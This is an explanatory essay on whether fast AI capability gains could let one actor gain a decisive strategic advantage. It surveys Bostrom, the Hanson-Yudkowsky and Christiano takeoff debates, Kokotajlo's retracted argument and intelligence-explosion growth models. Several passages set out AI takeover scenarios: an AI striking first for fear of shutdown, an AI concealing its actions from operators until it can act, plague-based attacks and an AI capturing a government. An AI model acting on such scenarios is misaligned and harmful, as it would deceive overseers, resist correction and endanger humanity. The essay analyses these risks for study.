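# Sudden AI capability gains and the stability of a multipolar AI world

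## What a multipolar AI world is and why a sudden jump could end it

In a multipolar AI world, several actors hold roughly comparable power in artificial intelligence and none can dominate the others. The actors may be states, companies, or AI systems pursuing their own goals. Some philosophers, forecasters and security analysts argue that such a world could be unstable because AI might improve so quickly that whoever was ahead would gain a brief but overwhelming lead. The leader could use it to disable everyone else, and the others, seeing this coming, could attack first.

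### Vocabulary

"Multipolar" comes from international relations, where polarity means the number of great powers. In the convention that the Munich Security Conference follows, a unipolar system has one great power, a bipolar system has two, and a multipolar system has more than two, usually at least four or five. Writers on AI use the term more loosely and also count a world with two evenly matched superpowers as multipolar, because neither can overrule the other. In a unipolar outcome, one actor, human or AI, can overrule everyone else.

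A unipolar outcome that lasts and holds at the highest level of decision-making is a singleton, a term introduced by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a decision-maker that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A democratic world republic would qualify, as would a world dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful machine. Bostrom describes a decisive lead in AI as one route to a singleton, since the leader could stop others from catching up. With good enough surveillance, the singleton might then last forever.

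The end of a multipolar world could be good or bad. Bostrom says a good singleton could end arms races, but warns that a bad one would bring down a whole civilisation, because no neighbouring state would be left to invade it, outcompete it or take in its emigrants. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in *The Polarity Problem*, tentatively prefer a multipolar world. Suppose each new AI has a ten per cent chance of sharing humanity's values. A single winner would then probably not share them, whereas in a large population of AIs about a tenth would. This comparison assumes that each AI's values are independent of the others'. If developers trained them all in much the same way, they could all go wrong together. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also concede that humanity could become a casualty of endless fighting among AIs.

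*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that would perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes superintelligence as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". Takeoff is the period in which AI moves from roughly human level to far beyond it. Many writers expect an intelligence explosion to drive takeoff. AI systems would do the research that improves AI, the improved systems would do that research better, and progress would accelerate.

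Whether one project gains a large lead depends partly on how long takeoff lasts. Govind Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, puts a fast takeoff at hours to weeks and a slow one at months to years. In a fast takeoff the first project to start would be far ahead of all the others, while in a slow one several projects might be taking off at once, none with a massive lead. Pimpale expects today's language models to produce a slow takeoff because their training runs are long. The textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, describes an even more gradual takeoff, in which economies grow by 10 to 30 per cent a year before growth accelerates further, which would leave time to notice and correct problems.

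A discontinuity is a jump well above the earlier trend, measured in years of progress at the previous rate. If scores on a test have risen by two points a year and one new system adds twenty, the jump is worth about ten years. Takeoff can be fast without a discontinuity if progress speeds up smoothly and steeply.

Bostrom coined the term decisive strategic advantage (DSA) in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It means a lead, technological and otherwise, "sufficient to enable" its holder "to achieve complete world domination". World domination is hard to test for, so Pimpale proposes a working criterion: the actor can halt everyone else's development of stronger technology while continuing its own, and would plausibly be willing to do so. Bostrom's definition doesn't include willingness, and it is better left out here because a leader's ability and its willingness require different evidence.

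### Preventive and pre-emptive attack

A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, while a pre-emptive attack aims to forestall an attack that the attacker believes is imminent. Writers on AI often use "pre-emptive" for both. In an essay written at the research organisation Convergence Analysis, Mateusz uses it for a Chinese strike on an America close to building a dominating AI. By the stricter usage, that strike would be preventive unless China also expected an American attack at any moment.

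The leader can also have preventive motives. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether states might go to war to secure the advantages of AGI for themselves or to deny them to a rival. A country with AGI that bombs its competitor's data centres is acting preventively, as is a competitor that bombs first.

### Three kinds of actor

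Much confusion in this debate comes from moving a conclusion about one kind of actor to another.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume AI systems that plan strategically, seek power and act on their own goals. The first such system, if it knows that it is the first, has reason to attack every potential rival as soon as it can. It answers to no voters and has no allies to lose. It might also be less averse to risk than a government, and so accept worse odds. In an online discussion of Bostrom's book that Katja Grace opened with *Superintelligence 7* (2014), one reader observed that the United States would probably have refused a 50-50 gamble between world hegemony and destruction.

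Humanity is also a party to this contest. Rendall and colleagues point out that if people fear an AI will gain an advantage over them, and the AI expects them to shut it down, both may have an incentive to strike first even though both would prefer to cooperate. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, thinks peaceful bargains between humans and AI would be especially fragile, partly because AI capabilities are hard to measure and each side would struggle to make promises the other believes.

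Companies build the leading models, but they have no armies and operate inside states that do. In Grace's discussion, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that a project with a billion-dollar budget would still be smaller than the world's militaries even if its productivity rose a thousandfold. He thought an economically dominant firm was much more likely to have its assets confiscated than to start seizing other people's, unless what counts as valuable changed abruptly. If AI research capacity suddenly became most of what mattered, a company could go from holding 0.01 per cent of the world's resources to holding 90 per cent. Without such a change, a company would have to rely on what Pimpale calls covert capabilities, such as a secret drone swarm, which lose their value once the state learns of them.

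States have territory, large armed forces and, in the cases that matter most, nuclear weapons. A state that falls somewhat behind in one technology can still use older ones to deter an attack. Even great superiority does not guarantee control. Mateusz points to the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the side that was stronger by every measure failed to impose the government it wanted. States also rule out some means. Pimpale gives the example of a bioweapon that kills 99 per cent of humanity and spares a chosen few, which a terrorist group might see as a path to domination but a democracy could not use.

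So an AI system might be able to overthrow human civilisation even when no government could use AI to subdue another, a possibility Mateusz explicitly allows for. It could also cause a catastrophe without a DSA, through an attack that destroyed both humanity and itself. It is also a mistake to infer parity between states from parity between companies. If two American laboratories are equally advanced, that is very little evidence of parity between the United States and China, particularly if Washington could take over both laboratories.

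### The argument in five premises

Put together from its various proponents, the case for instability runs as follows.

1. One actor's AI capability can jump quickly.
2. The other actors lag behind for long enough to matter.
3. The leader can turn its lead into power to disable them.
4. The leader has reason to use that power before the lead fades.
5. The rivals foresee this and have reason to strike first.

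Whether AI capability can jump is partly a theoretical question. Growth models show when AI-driven research would accelerate itself and when it would slow down. Measurements of AI progress show whether jumps have happened so far, and the history of other technologies gives some idea of how common they are. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) disputes the sceptical position, which it summarises as the view that discontinuous jumps are very rare, innovation spreads through trade and theft, and coalitions form against any frontrunner.

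Researchers can measure lag more directly by timing how long a follower takes to match the leader's current capabilities. But these figures describe the present and mostly cover released models, while Premise 2 concerns a future moment when the leader might be hiding its best system or spies might already have stolen it. Growth models help again because they indicate whether a lead tends to widen or close.

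The third premise has the least direct evidence, because nobody has yet used AI to disarm a nuclear power. The indirect evidence comes from conflict models, military analysis and the record of past weapons monopolies. The former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner argues in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024) that those who have superintelligence will wield "complete dominance" over those who don't. The mechanisms usually proposed are sensors that find hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers, or a missile defence that lets nothing through. According to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures could thwart such efforts and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. A new weapon also takes time to develop and deploy, because it requires physical experiments, factories and soldiers who know how to use it.

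Game theory is the natural tool for analyzing premise 4, and wargames and history can check its conclusions. Pimpale reasons that an actor willing to dominate should take the first workable opportunity, because waiting gives competitors time to catch up. This holds only if the lead is going to shrink. A leader who expects to pull further ahead can wait, and the pressure to act then falls on the followers. Even a leader with a reason to attack may not do so. In the late 1940s, the United States alone had atomic bombs and knew that the Soviet Union was developing them, but it did not attack.

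*My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a blog post on Astral Codex Ten, uses the same episode to explain premise 5. If Russia hears that America will have nuclear weapons next year, it can surrender or try a desperate gambit to destroy the programme. Researchers can use game theory to examine when such a gambit is worth trying, and policy analysis to assess whether sabotage would work. Past strikes on weapons programmes show what governments have dared to do, and wargames and surveys give some sense of how officials and experts might react. Rendall and colleagues list several grounds for doubt: leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks may not work, and it is hard to imagine either nuclear superpower going to war over a rival's ostensibly harmless computing. But they also cite the Cuban missile crisis as a precedent for running nuclear risks rather than accepting a shift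 in power.

The first four premises must all hold, so they are less likely to be true together than any one is alone. Someone who gave each a 70 per cent chance, assuming the ones before it were true, would give all four together a 24 per cent chance. Premise 5 depends only on what rivals believe, so a government may attack even if it is wrong to think that its competitor is months from an unbeatable weapon. But the same fear could also have a calming effect. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope that a credible threat of sabotage will deter anyone from making a bid for dominance.

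The essay *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* considers it implausible that a situation where nobody strikes and the leader does nothing would last. It argues that several groups are unlikely to hold a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) one after another without any of them using it to entrench itself. On that view, a multipolar world survives only if no nation ever gets a DSA, or if a nation that gets one gives it up.

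### The same six months, twice

Imagine two countries, Northland and Southland, which deter each other with nuclear missiles on submarines. Northland is six months ahead in AI.

In the first version, technology advances at its present pace. Northland is half a year ahead, which might give it better software for interpreting sonar. Southland varies its patrol routes until it has equivalent software the following spring. Northland's advantage is too small to justify starting a war.

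In the second version, AI takes over research and makes technology advance twenty times as fast. Northland reaches this point first, and Southland follows six months later, the same lag as before. In those six months Northland makes ten years' worth of progress, and it may have sensors that can track submarines designed to hide from much older equipment. The technological gap is roughly the lag multiplied by the speed-up, so even a tenfold speed-up would turn six months into five years.

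Shulman and Armstrong (2011) argued that in an intelligence explosion, rivals a few months behind could be many technological generations behind, and that a lead that large is much more likely than a one-generation lead to let the leader safely disarm a nuclear power. Even a lead that large may not be enough. If Northland needs two years to manufacture and deploy its sensors, Southland will have had eighteen months of accelerated research of its own by the time they are in the water.

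In December 2026 the strongest public models come from American companies. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra top the capabilities index of the research institute Epoch AI, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which Hong published in 2026. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of economically valuable work. AI already does a growing share of AI research. Rendall and colleagues say coding agents play a crucial role in AI engineering, and suggest that this may arguably show the early stages of an intelligence explosion.

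## Arguments over whether a small lead becomes a decisive one

### Feedback and the frontrunner

The idea that a small lead could quickly become an overwhelming one grew out of a short argument by the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that could far surpass even the cleverest human in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design better ones and set off what Good called an "intelligence explosion". History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* traces the later idea of a technological singularity to the paper.

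But a machine cleverer than any one person may not be better at designing machines than the thousands of people who design them together. Each new design might also be harder to find than the last, in which case the explosion would stall. The argument also does not cover what happens if several laboratories build such machines in the same year.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) turned Good's idea into a ratio:

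rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort going into a system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how much effort a given improvement requires. At first, human researchers supply the effort. Beyond a point that Bostrom calls the crossover, the system itself supplies most of it, so each improvement adds to the effort available for the next.

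Suppose a system has a capability of 100, and each unit of effort raises it by one point. A human team that supplies 10 units a month will raise it by 10 points every month. If the system instead supplies effort equal to a tenth of its own capability, it gains 10 points in the first month, 11 in the second and about 12 in the third, and it doubles roughly every seven months. But if the effort needed per point rises in proportion to capability, growth stays at 10 points a month, so feedback doesn't guarantee an explosion. Bostrom thought recalcitrance, his term for how strongly a system resists improvement, might be low around the human level. This could happen if a single missing insight were holding back a system whose other parts already worked, or if plenty of computing hardware were already available to run it.

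On this account, a frontrunner pulls away because, after the crossover, most of its progress comes from its own system and rivals can't easily share it. Bostrom also expected the nearest competitor to be months or a few years behind, as in past technology races, which is longer than a fast takeoff would last. AI Impacts, a research group, gives Bostrom's categories as minutes to days for a fast takeoff, months or years for a moderate one, and decades or centuries for a slow one. Most of what people now call slow takeoff would therefore count as moderate for Bostrom, who thought a moderate takeoff could produce either one winner or several.

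Bostrom also expected an AI to use a decisive lead more readily than a government would. It could tolerate more risk, be confident of its plan, have no internal factions, and pursue a goal that always benefits from more resources. The argument depends heavily on that last condition, because an AI with easily satisfied goals would have less to gain from domination, although it might still attack out of fear.

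### One project or the whole economy

Six years before Bostrom's book, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about a very similar scenario on the blog they then shared. In *Whence Your Abstractions?* and the posts around it, they mostly disagreed about whether rapid growth would happen inside one project or across the economy.

Yudkowsky starts from the claim that the processes behind past improvements hardly ever improved themselves. Natural selection produced cats and butterflies but seldom changed how natural selection works, though sexual reproduction was one exception. Humans produced science with brains much like those of the first farmers. An AI that could redesign itself would have no part that stayed fixed like this. Yudkowsky compared ordinary progress to a labourer pushing a wheelbarrow at constant speed, and self-improvement to a wheelbarrow that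 moves faster the further it has gone. In his account, self-improvement achieves little below some threshold of ability. An optimising compiler, for example, makes other programs run faster but cannot keep speeding itself up forever. Above the threshold, ability rises very steeply, which Yudkowsky called "FOOM".

A small lead might not become decisive if each further step needs exponentially more effort. Yudkowsky replied that natural selection acted on our ancestors with roughly constant pressure and did not need exponentially more time for each gain. This is evidence about the range between apes and humans, and weaker evidence about levels above it. Yudkowsky described such comparisons as analogies that are useful, at best, for qualitative predictions.

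In *Foom Debate, Again*, Hanson asks how often anything comparable has happened. Dozens of factors have helped or hindered growth over the last few million years, but Hanson counts only three sudden and lasting jumps in the overall growth rate: the arrival of humans, of farming and of industry. Each spread its gains more equally than the one before, and Hanson attributes all three mainly to better ways of sharing innovations. Hanson calls this record a weak prior, and three cases could hardly support a strong one. The trend towards equality is not very reassuring either, since the industrial jump still helped a handful of European states conquer much of the world.

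Hanson also doubts that one project could improve intelligence all at once. In a 2014 passage that Brundage quotes in a review of *Superintelligence*, Hanson describes intelligence as skill at many mental tasks, each relying on well-made parts, so "there's no one place to improve it". Large language models have since weakened this objection, because a single training method improves coding, translation and mathematics together. But several companies use much the same method, which fits Hanson's view that innovations spread.

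Hanson, quoted by Muehlhauser, describes a local explosion in which a small team's AI becomes better at innovation or theft than the rest of the world combined. Theft is the easier of the two, because an AI that excelled only at breaking into computers could take what others had invented without having to out-invent them.

Hanson expected advanced projects to go on depending on suppliers and customers, as firms do now. Yudkowsky replied that a typical computer did most of its own work rather than sending hard calculations to distant specialised machines. That was a fair reply in 2008, but today people who use large language models usually send calculations to remote data centres full of specialised chips, and the leading AI companies depend on other firms to manufacture those chips. A project that cut itself off from the economy would soon have trouble expanding.

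They also disagreed about whether expecting a race creates one. Hanson warned against "total tech wars", in which each side refuses to share a technology because it expects the other to use it for total victory. He argued that any technology can produce such a war if enough people expect one. Yudkowsky thought this was true only of moderately steep technologies, where a project pulls ahead if everyone hoards discoveries but not if everyone shares them. He thought AI was more like a cliff, where one further discovery could give its owner the option of taking over, even after years of sharing. He argued that an unfriendly AI would take over the universe if doing so were worth 1,000 to it and trade were worth only 10.

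Hanson agreed that an AI which saw itself in a total war would fight, but said that Yudkowsky still had to explain why AI is so much more winner-take-all than every earlier technology. The payoffs don't justify that claim, because the one for takeover applies only if the takeover succeeds. If a takeover had a one in 200 chance of success and failure were worth nothing, its expected value would be 5, and trading would be better.

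Hanson did allow for a sudden local gain from one technology, the emulation of human brains. If a group made the last breakthrough needed when the computers to run emulations already cost far less than human wages, it could become enormously rich. This is close to Bostrom's case of the single missing insight. In both, a jump requires that everything except one piece already be in place.

### Slightly worse systems come first

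*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a later account on Astral Codex Ten, describes Paul Christiano as Hanson's successor on the gradualist side. Christiano expects AI to transform the world within years but doubts that it will do so without a build-up. His 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds" calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 per cent a year, compared with roughly 3 per cent today. Growth that fast would be unprecedented for the world economy and would leave policymakers only a few years to respond.

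Christiano's main reason is that a slightly worse AI will probably come before an incredibly intelligent one and be nearly as useful, economically and militarily. If so, other states and companies will already be using something almost as good when the leader's new system arrives. The leader would gain far less from it than from the same system in 2018.

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) returned to Christiano's essay three years later. Yudkowsky accepted that there is always some precursor but denied that the precursor must have nearly the same effect. Yudkowsky estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of the human brain's design but far less than 10 per cent of humanity's impact. Christiano had already responded to the chimpanzee example in the essay, arguing that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas developers select AI for usefulness at every stage,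 so its usefulness should rise more evenly. Yudkowsky replied that the example still shows that a small change in design can bring a wide range of new abilities at once.

In another of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI that can hide 95 per cent of what it is doing from its operators has reason to wait until it can hide everything, and then to act. Its ability might improve smoothly, but its behaviour would change abruptly. Military thresholds can work in the same way. A country that can find nineteen of its rival's twenty missile submarines still faces retaliation from the twentieth, so it can disarm its rival only once it can find all twenty. But the rival may notice the first nineteen becoming vulnerable and have time to respond.

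So Christiano could be right that takeoff will be slow and still be wrong about the balance of power. World output may also be a poor warning signal. Yudkowsky expects growth to stay near its trend until very late, because regulation and slow adoption limit AI's effect on the economy. Researchers can design a vaccine in a day, but approving it takes much longer. Christiano himself gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

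### How Kokotajlo's three-year lead shrank

Christiano has also described a future like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. In 2019, Kokotajlo accepted this picture for the sake of argument and still saw at least a 30 per cent chance that one project, or one AI, would gain the ability to take over the world.

The argument starts from the claim that a 30-year technological lead would have been decisive in the industrial era. A fighter plane could shoot down planes 30 years older until it ran out of ammunition, and Kokotajlo thought that the Germany of 1939 could have beaten the whole world of 1910. This comparison overstates Germany's advantage, because its tanks and aircraft would soon have needed fuel and parts that the economy of 1910 could not supply in quantity. But if 30 years was roughly enough then, and progress becomes 10 to 100 times faster, the equivalent lead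 is 0.3 to 3 years. Leads of that size are fairly common among technology projects.

The leader would then have to keep its lead for the few years of the takeoff. Kokotajlo imagined projects that each discover ideas and choose whether to publish or hoard them. The leader can use everything that is public plus its own secrets, so it can stay ahead of each rival without making more discoveries than the rest of the world combined. Spies and leaks would narrow the gap, but Kokotajlo didn't expect them to speed up 10 to 100 times along with technological progress. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build a bomb. Rich investors or governments could fund the project while it kept its discoveries off the market.

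Yudkowsky had considered a similar problem in the section of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* on local and distributed explosions. If knowledge helps to produce more knowledge, the most advanced country should keep pulling further ahead, but the spread of knowledge across borders prevents this. Kokotajlo in effect replied that a company can guard its knowledge better than a country can.

In January 2021, Kokotajlo withdrew the argument's key step. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* explains that this step confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Kokotajlo illustrated the difference with two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway.

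Say the cars reach the start of the ramp three seconds apart, each travelling at 10 metres per second, so the first is 30 metres ahead. From there each accelerates by 2 metres per second every second, using only its own engine. Ten seconds after the first car reaches the ramp, it is travelling at 30 metres per second and is 81 metres ahead. The distance between the cars has grown, but the gap in time is still three seconds, because the second car is repeating everything the first one did.

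Now suppose a wind supplies 90 per cent of the acceleration, pushing both cars equally from the moment the first one reaches the ramp. The engines supply the remaining tenth. The first car's engine starts when that car reaches the ramp, and the second car's engine starts three seconds later. The first car again reaches 30 metres per second after ten seconds, but it is now only about 35 metres ahead, and the second car takes little more than a second to cover that distance. The lead has grown slightly in metres but shrunk by more than half in seconds.

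If a leading project makes 10 per cent of its new discoveries in-house and gets the rest from public discoveries that any project can use, its lead in time will shrink as the whole field speeds up. To stay three years ahead while everyone innovates ten times faster, it needs ten times as many secret ideas. Kokotajlo judged this almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead during the twentieth century.

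The correction removes most of the benefit that the frontrunner was supposed to get from faster progress. Suppose a project is 3 years ahead but needs a 30-year lead to dominate. If shared discoveries make everyone ten times faster, it may need a lead of only 3 years, but its own lead shrinks to 0.3 years, which is still a tenth of what it needs. In the earlier example, Northland pulled far ahead by making ten years of progress in six months, because Southland got none of the acceleration until it had automated research for itself. If Southland could have rented or copied the same AI researchers from the first day, the gap would have stayed close to six months of progress at the old pace.

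### What survived the retraction

Kokotajlo still believed that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be decisive in a soft takeoff and that such leads are reasonably common, but no longer had the original reason for expecting the lead to last. In the discussion below the review, Kokotajlo said the corrected argument pointed to nearly the opposite conclusion, that a decisive advantage is harder to gain the more widely a takeoff is distributed. Even so, Kokotajlo thought such an advantage was probably more likely this time than in earlier accelerations, because spying and leaking would not speed up as much as the technology.

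Research during a takeoff might also be unevenly distributed. Kokotajlo thought that a single corporation doing 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough for a decisive strategic advantage. The comparison with identical cars does not apply here, because this firm does more research than any other. Suppose everyone starts level, the firm keeps its 30 per cent secret, and all the others publish. After three years at a steady pace, the others have 70 per cent of the research the firm has, and they need about another fifteen months to catch up. If the firm does only 10 per cent of the research, they need four months. Fifteen months is well within Kokotajlo's range, and four months is at its lower edge. Theft, independent rediscovery or a general acceleration of research would shorten both delays.

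Kokotajlo imagined such a firm taking over the US government from within, through lobbying, activism and "maybe some skullduggery", rather than fighting the United States. By then, the firm's own AI systems would probably have taken over the firm. This is not absurd, since small groups have gained control of large organisations before, but it depends on political skill as well as technology. Christiano thought it plausible that a major power could pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, and expected this to happen over shorter periods as progress accelerates. By the end, neither ruled out a decisive lead for a state, and their remaining disagreement was mainly about companies.

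### An advantage in one weapon

All these arguments compare overall technological levels, but an attacker may not need to be ahead in everything. In *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* (2016), Sotala asked which abilities an AI would have to master, and how well. In Sotala's example, an AI becomes good enough at biological warfare to overwhelm human defences and is moderately good at logistics and production, but never has to become vastly more intelligent than humans in every area. It releases several plagues, then uses legally purchased drone factories to build its own infrastructure and occupy abandoned facilities.

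Sotala thinks a small edge could be decisive because attack may be easier than defence. A single plague can require a response costing millions, and defenders have to succeed every time. Sotala quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier on attackers' advantages, but Schneier also observes that society has mostly won so far, because attackers could not do enough damage to destroy it.

An AI that depends on human-run power stations could not safely destroy civilisation until it was able to replace them. If it only wants to calculate digits of pi, it can accept any number of deaths, but if it cares about living humans, it needs a gentler and more difficult plan. An AI that expects humans to destroy it might attack before it is sure that it can rebuild.

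Sotala shows how an AI could defeat humanity with a plague, without a sudden jump in capability, but the example applies less well to a contest among AIs, which don't catch diseases. A plague could still stop rival AIs by killing the people who run their power supply, though this becomes harder as they automate that supply. A state that attacked another with a plague would risk infecting its own population. To be decisive, a narrow lead would have to be in a weapon that works against the particular rival and spares the attacker, such as a cyberattack that corrupts a competitor's training run.

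### Why several comparable AIs may be likelier than one

In a close race, the leader has little time to improve itself and then turn that improvement into power. If training a successor takes three to six months and the nearest rival is six months behind, the leader gets one or two new generations before the rival reaches the leader's starting point. The leader's advantage would multiply only if its capability doubled in much less time than the length of its lead.

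Today's methods also seem to have diminishing returns. Each equal reduction in a language model's prediction error requires multiplying the resources used in training. New chips and power stations take months or years to build, however quickly an AI can think. Some routes to domination are slow for other reasons. Elections happen every few years, and making enough money to buy up the world's computing power would probably take more than a few months. Cyberattack is the most plausible quick route, but nobody knows how well a much more capable AI would do against defenders who also had advanced AI.

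Coalitions would further weaken the leader's position. In strategy games such as *Civilization*, a large empire can build more cities and do more research, which makes it grow larger still. This usually leads to victory against computer-controlled opponents. Human opponents, however, notice and unite against the strongest player, who may be able to beat any one of them but not all of them together. Several AIs that emerged at about the same time could likewise unite against the strongest one.

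Real coalitions form more slowly than those in a game, where everyone can see the map and talk instantly. An AI project can also hide its progress. Kokotajlo doubted in 2019 that rivals would pool their research easily, because AI progress depended heavily on a few talented people talking face to face. He added that a coalition that succeeded could become the dominant project. AIs might also stay united on a scale that human empires could not, since copies of one system could share goals and communicate quickly.

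Several comparable AIs seem more likely than a single dominant one as long as the race is close and each generation takes months to train. A single dominant AI would become more likely if AI systems learned to improve themselves without retraining, or if better software around a model brought large gains within days. A project six months ahead could then go through dozens of rounds of improvement before its rival began.

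### Quantities left to measure

Christiano and Yudkowsky can both cite smoothly growing inputs and surprising outputs to support their views, so test results are more likely than another analogy to settle their dispute. Researchers can also measure the lag between rivals.

What the wind represents in Kokotajlo's example is harder to observe. To measure it, researchers would need to know what share of a leading project's progress comes from its own secrets, and how long those secrets last before rivals steal or rediscover them.

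Researchers could in principle measure both recalcitrance, by comparing how much research effort successive improvements have required, and the time it takes to go from one generation of AI to the next. Those measurements would not cover the military question of how quickly an attacker can turn a new capability into a working weapon compared with how quickly its target can respond.

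## Growth models: when a lead widens and when it closes

Bostrom's ratio of effort to recalcitrance gives the speed of progress at a given moment. To work out whether progress then speeds up or slows down, researchers have borrowed equations from economists who study how research makes countries richer. Most of these models describe a single AI developer, but they also help show how far ahead of a rival it could get.

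### The threshold for accelerating progress

In these models, software means everything that improves AI apart from extra computing power, such as better algorithms, training data and tools built around an AI model. Software has doubled when the same chips can run twice as many AI systems doing research, or when some other improvement helps research just as much. Research effort improves software, and once AI systems do the research, better software provides more research effort. But ideas get harder to find, so each doubling takes more work than the one before.

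Which effect is stronger depends on r, which *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) defines as the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If r is 1, a laboratory that has spent 100 researcher-years on its software needs another 100 for the next doubling, 200 for the one after that, and 400 for the third. If its AI systems now do the work of 100 researchers, that AI workforce also doubles each time, from 100 to 200 to 400, so every doubling takes one year.

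If r is 2, software doubles each time total effort grows by 41 per cent. The next three doublings need 41, 59 and 83 researcher-years, and the growing workforce finishes them in about 5, 3.5 and 2.5 months. If r is one half, total effort has to quadruple for each doubling, and the same three doublings take 3, 6 and 12 years. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. Progress accelerates only if r is above 1, which means that doubling total effort more than doubles the software. If r is below 1, progress slows even though AI does all the research.

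This version assumes that twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. In practice they duplicate each other's work and share a limited number of chips. Davidson and Houlden therefore add a second number, p, which changes the multiplier to 2^(p(1/r − 1)). At their central value for p, 0.3, doubling the workforce makes progress only 23 per cent faster. The threshold stays where it was, but progress speeds up or slows down more gently. If the first doubling took 100 days, the next four would take this long:

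| r | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 100 days | 137 | 187 | 255 | 348 |
| 1.0 | 100 days | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1.2 | 100 days | 97 | 93 | 90 | 87 |
| 3.6 | 100 days | 86 | 74 | 64 | 55 |

The values 0.4, 1.2 and 3.6 are Davidson and Houlden's low, central and high estimates of r. Above the threshold, doubling times shrink fast enough that infinitely many doublings would take a finite time. When r is 3.6, they would take 717 days, after which software would be infinitely good. Nobody expects that to happen, so Davidson and Houlden cap how good software can get and let r fall to zero as software approaches the cap.

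### How much progress fits into a year

Davidson and Houlden, writing for the research organisation Forethought, start from the point when AI can replace every researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. They hold computing power constant from then on. In their model, software progress immediately becomes 2 to 32 times faster, with a central estimate of 8.

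Davidson and Houlden reached their central estimate of r by adjusting Epoch AI's estimate of about 1.4 for computer vision. They doubled it because more efficient training also makes models more capable, then raised it to 4 to account for improvements made after the main training run. They then cut it to 3 because the supply of chips for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers would no longer get ever larger machines on which to find easy improvements, and to 1.2 because returns will probably have worsened by 2030.

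Small changes in this chain can reverse the conclusion. The factor of two for capability, for example, was a compromise between about 1.7, from small machine-learning experiments, and about 2.5, from studies of human productivity. With 1.7, the result is almost exactly at the threshold. Davidson and Houlden give only about a 60 per cent probability that progress would accelerate after the initial speed-up.

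Davidson and Houlden also estimate a probability of about 60 per cent that software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about 20 per cent that it would compress more than ten. For the same amounts of progress in four months, their estimates are about 40 and 10 per cent respectively. A year of progress means a year at the recent rate, which includes the contribution from growth in computing power. Since they attribute half of that progress to software, achieving three years of it through software alone requires six years' worth of software improvements.

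At the central values, the feedback adds little to the speed-up. Software starts out doubling every 11 days instead of every three months. The ceiling is 44 doublings away, but r drops below 1 after about seven, which take less than three months. By then the speed-up has risen only from eightfold to a little over ninefold. Most of the acceleration comes from the sudden addition of so many AI researchers, and the feedback mainly keeps the pace from falling again.

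If the leader made three years of progress in one, a six-month lag would equal 18 months of progress at today's rate. This is far less than the ten years Northland gained over Southland with a twentyfold speed-up. Davidson and Houlden think a thirtyfold speed-up would require a major paradigm shift.

The ceiling on software progress is the most speculative estimate in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* The paper places it 6 to 16 factors of ten above the software that exists when automation arrives, partly by guessing how far human learning falls short of the best possible learning. In an online discussion of the paper, a co-author accepted that the true uncertainty is much wider than the simulated range. A wider range would make a very dramatic explosion more likely.

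### Whether a shortage of chips would stop the feedback

AI researchers test their ideas by running experiments, which need chips. According to Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), one of the strongest objections to a software explosion is that progress might at some point be unable to accelerate without more chips.

Whether an intelligence explosion can continue depends on how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. In Davidson and Houlden's central case, research input is the square root of the product of labour and computing power, so 900 times as much labour gives 30 times as much research input if computing power stays fixed. If research input were instead 2 ÷ (1/labour + 1/computing power), with both starting at 1, even infinite labour would only double it, and the explosion would end almost immediately.

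This second formula is less damaging than it looks, because its result depends on the assumption that labour and chips are evenly balanced today. If labour is a hundred times scarcer than that, the same formula allows about a hundredfold increase. A laboratory with a warehouse full of chips and one slow researcher would clearly gain a lot from more researchers, even if they could never replace the chips.

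Evidence on today's balance is mostly researchers' guesses. In interviews that Davidson and Houlden cite, AI researchers thought that having a tenth of the computing power would slow their progress by 40 per cent. In another survey, five researchers, none of whom had worked in a laboratory with 900 times as much labour, estimated that full automation would make AI progress 2 to 20 times faster.

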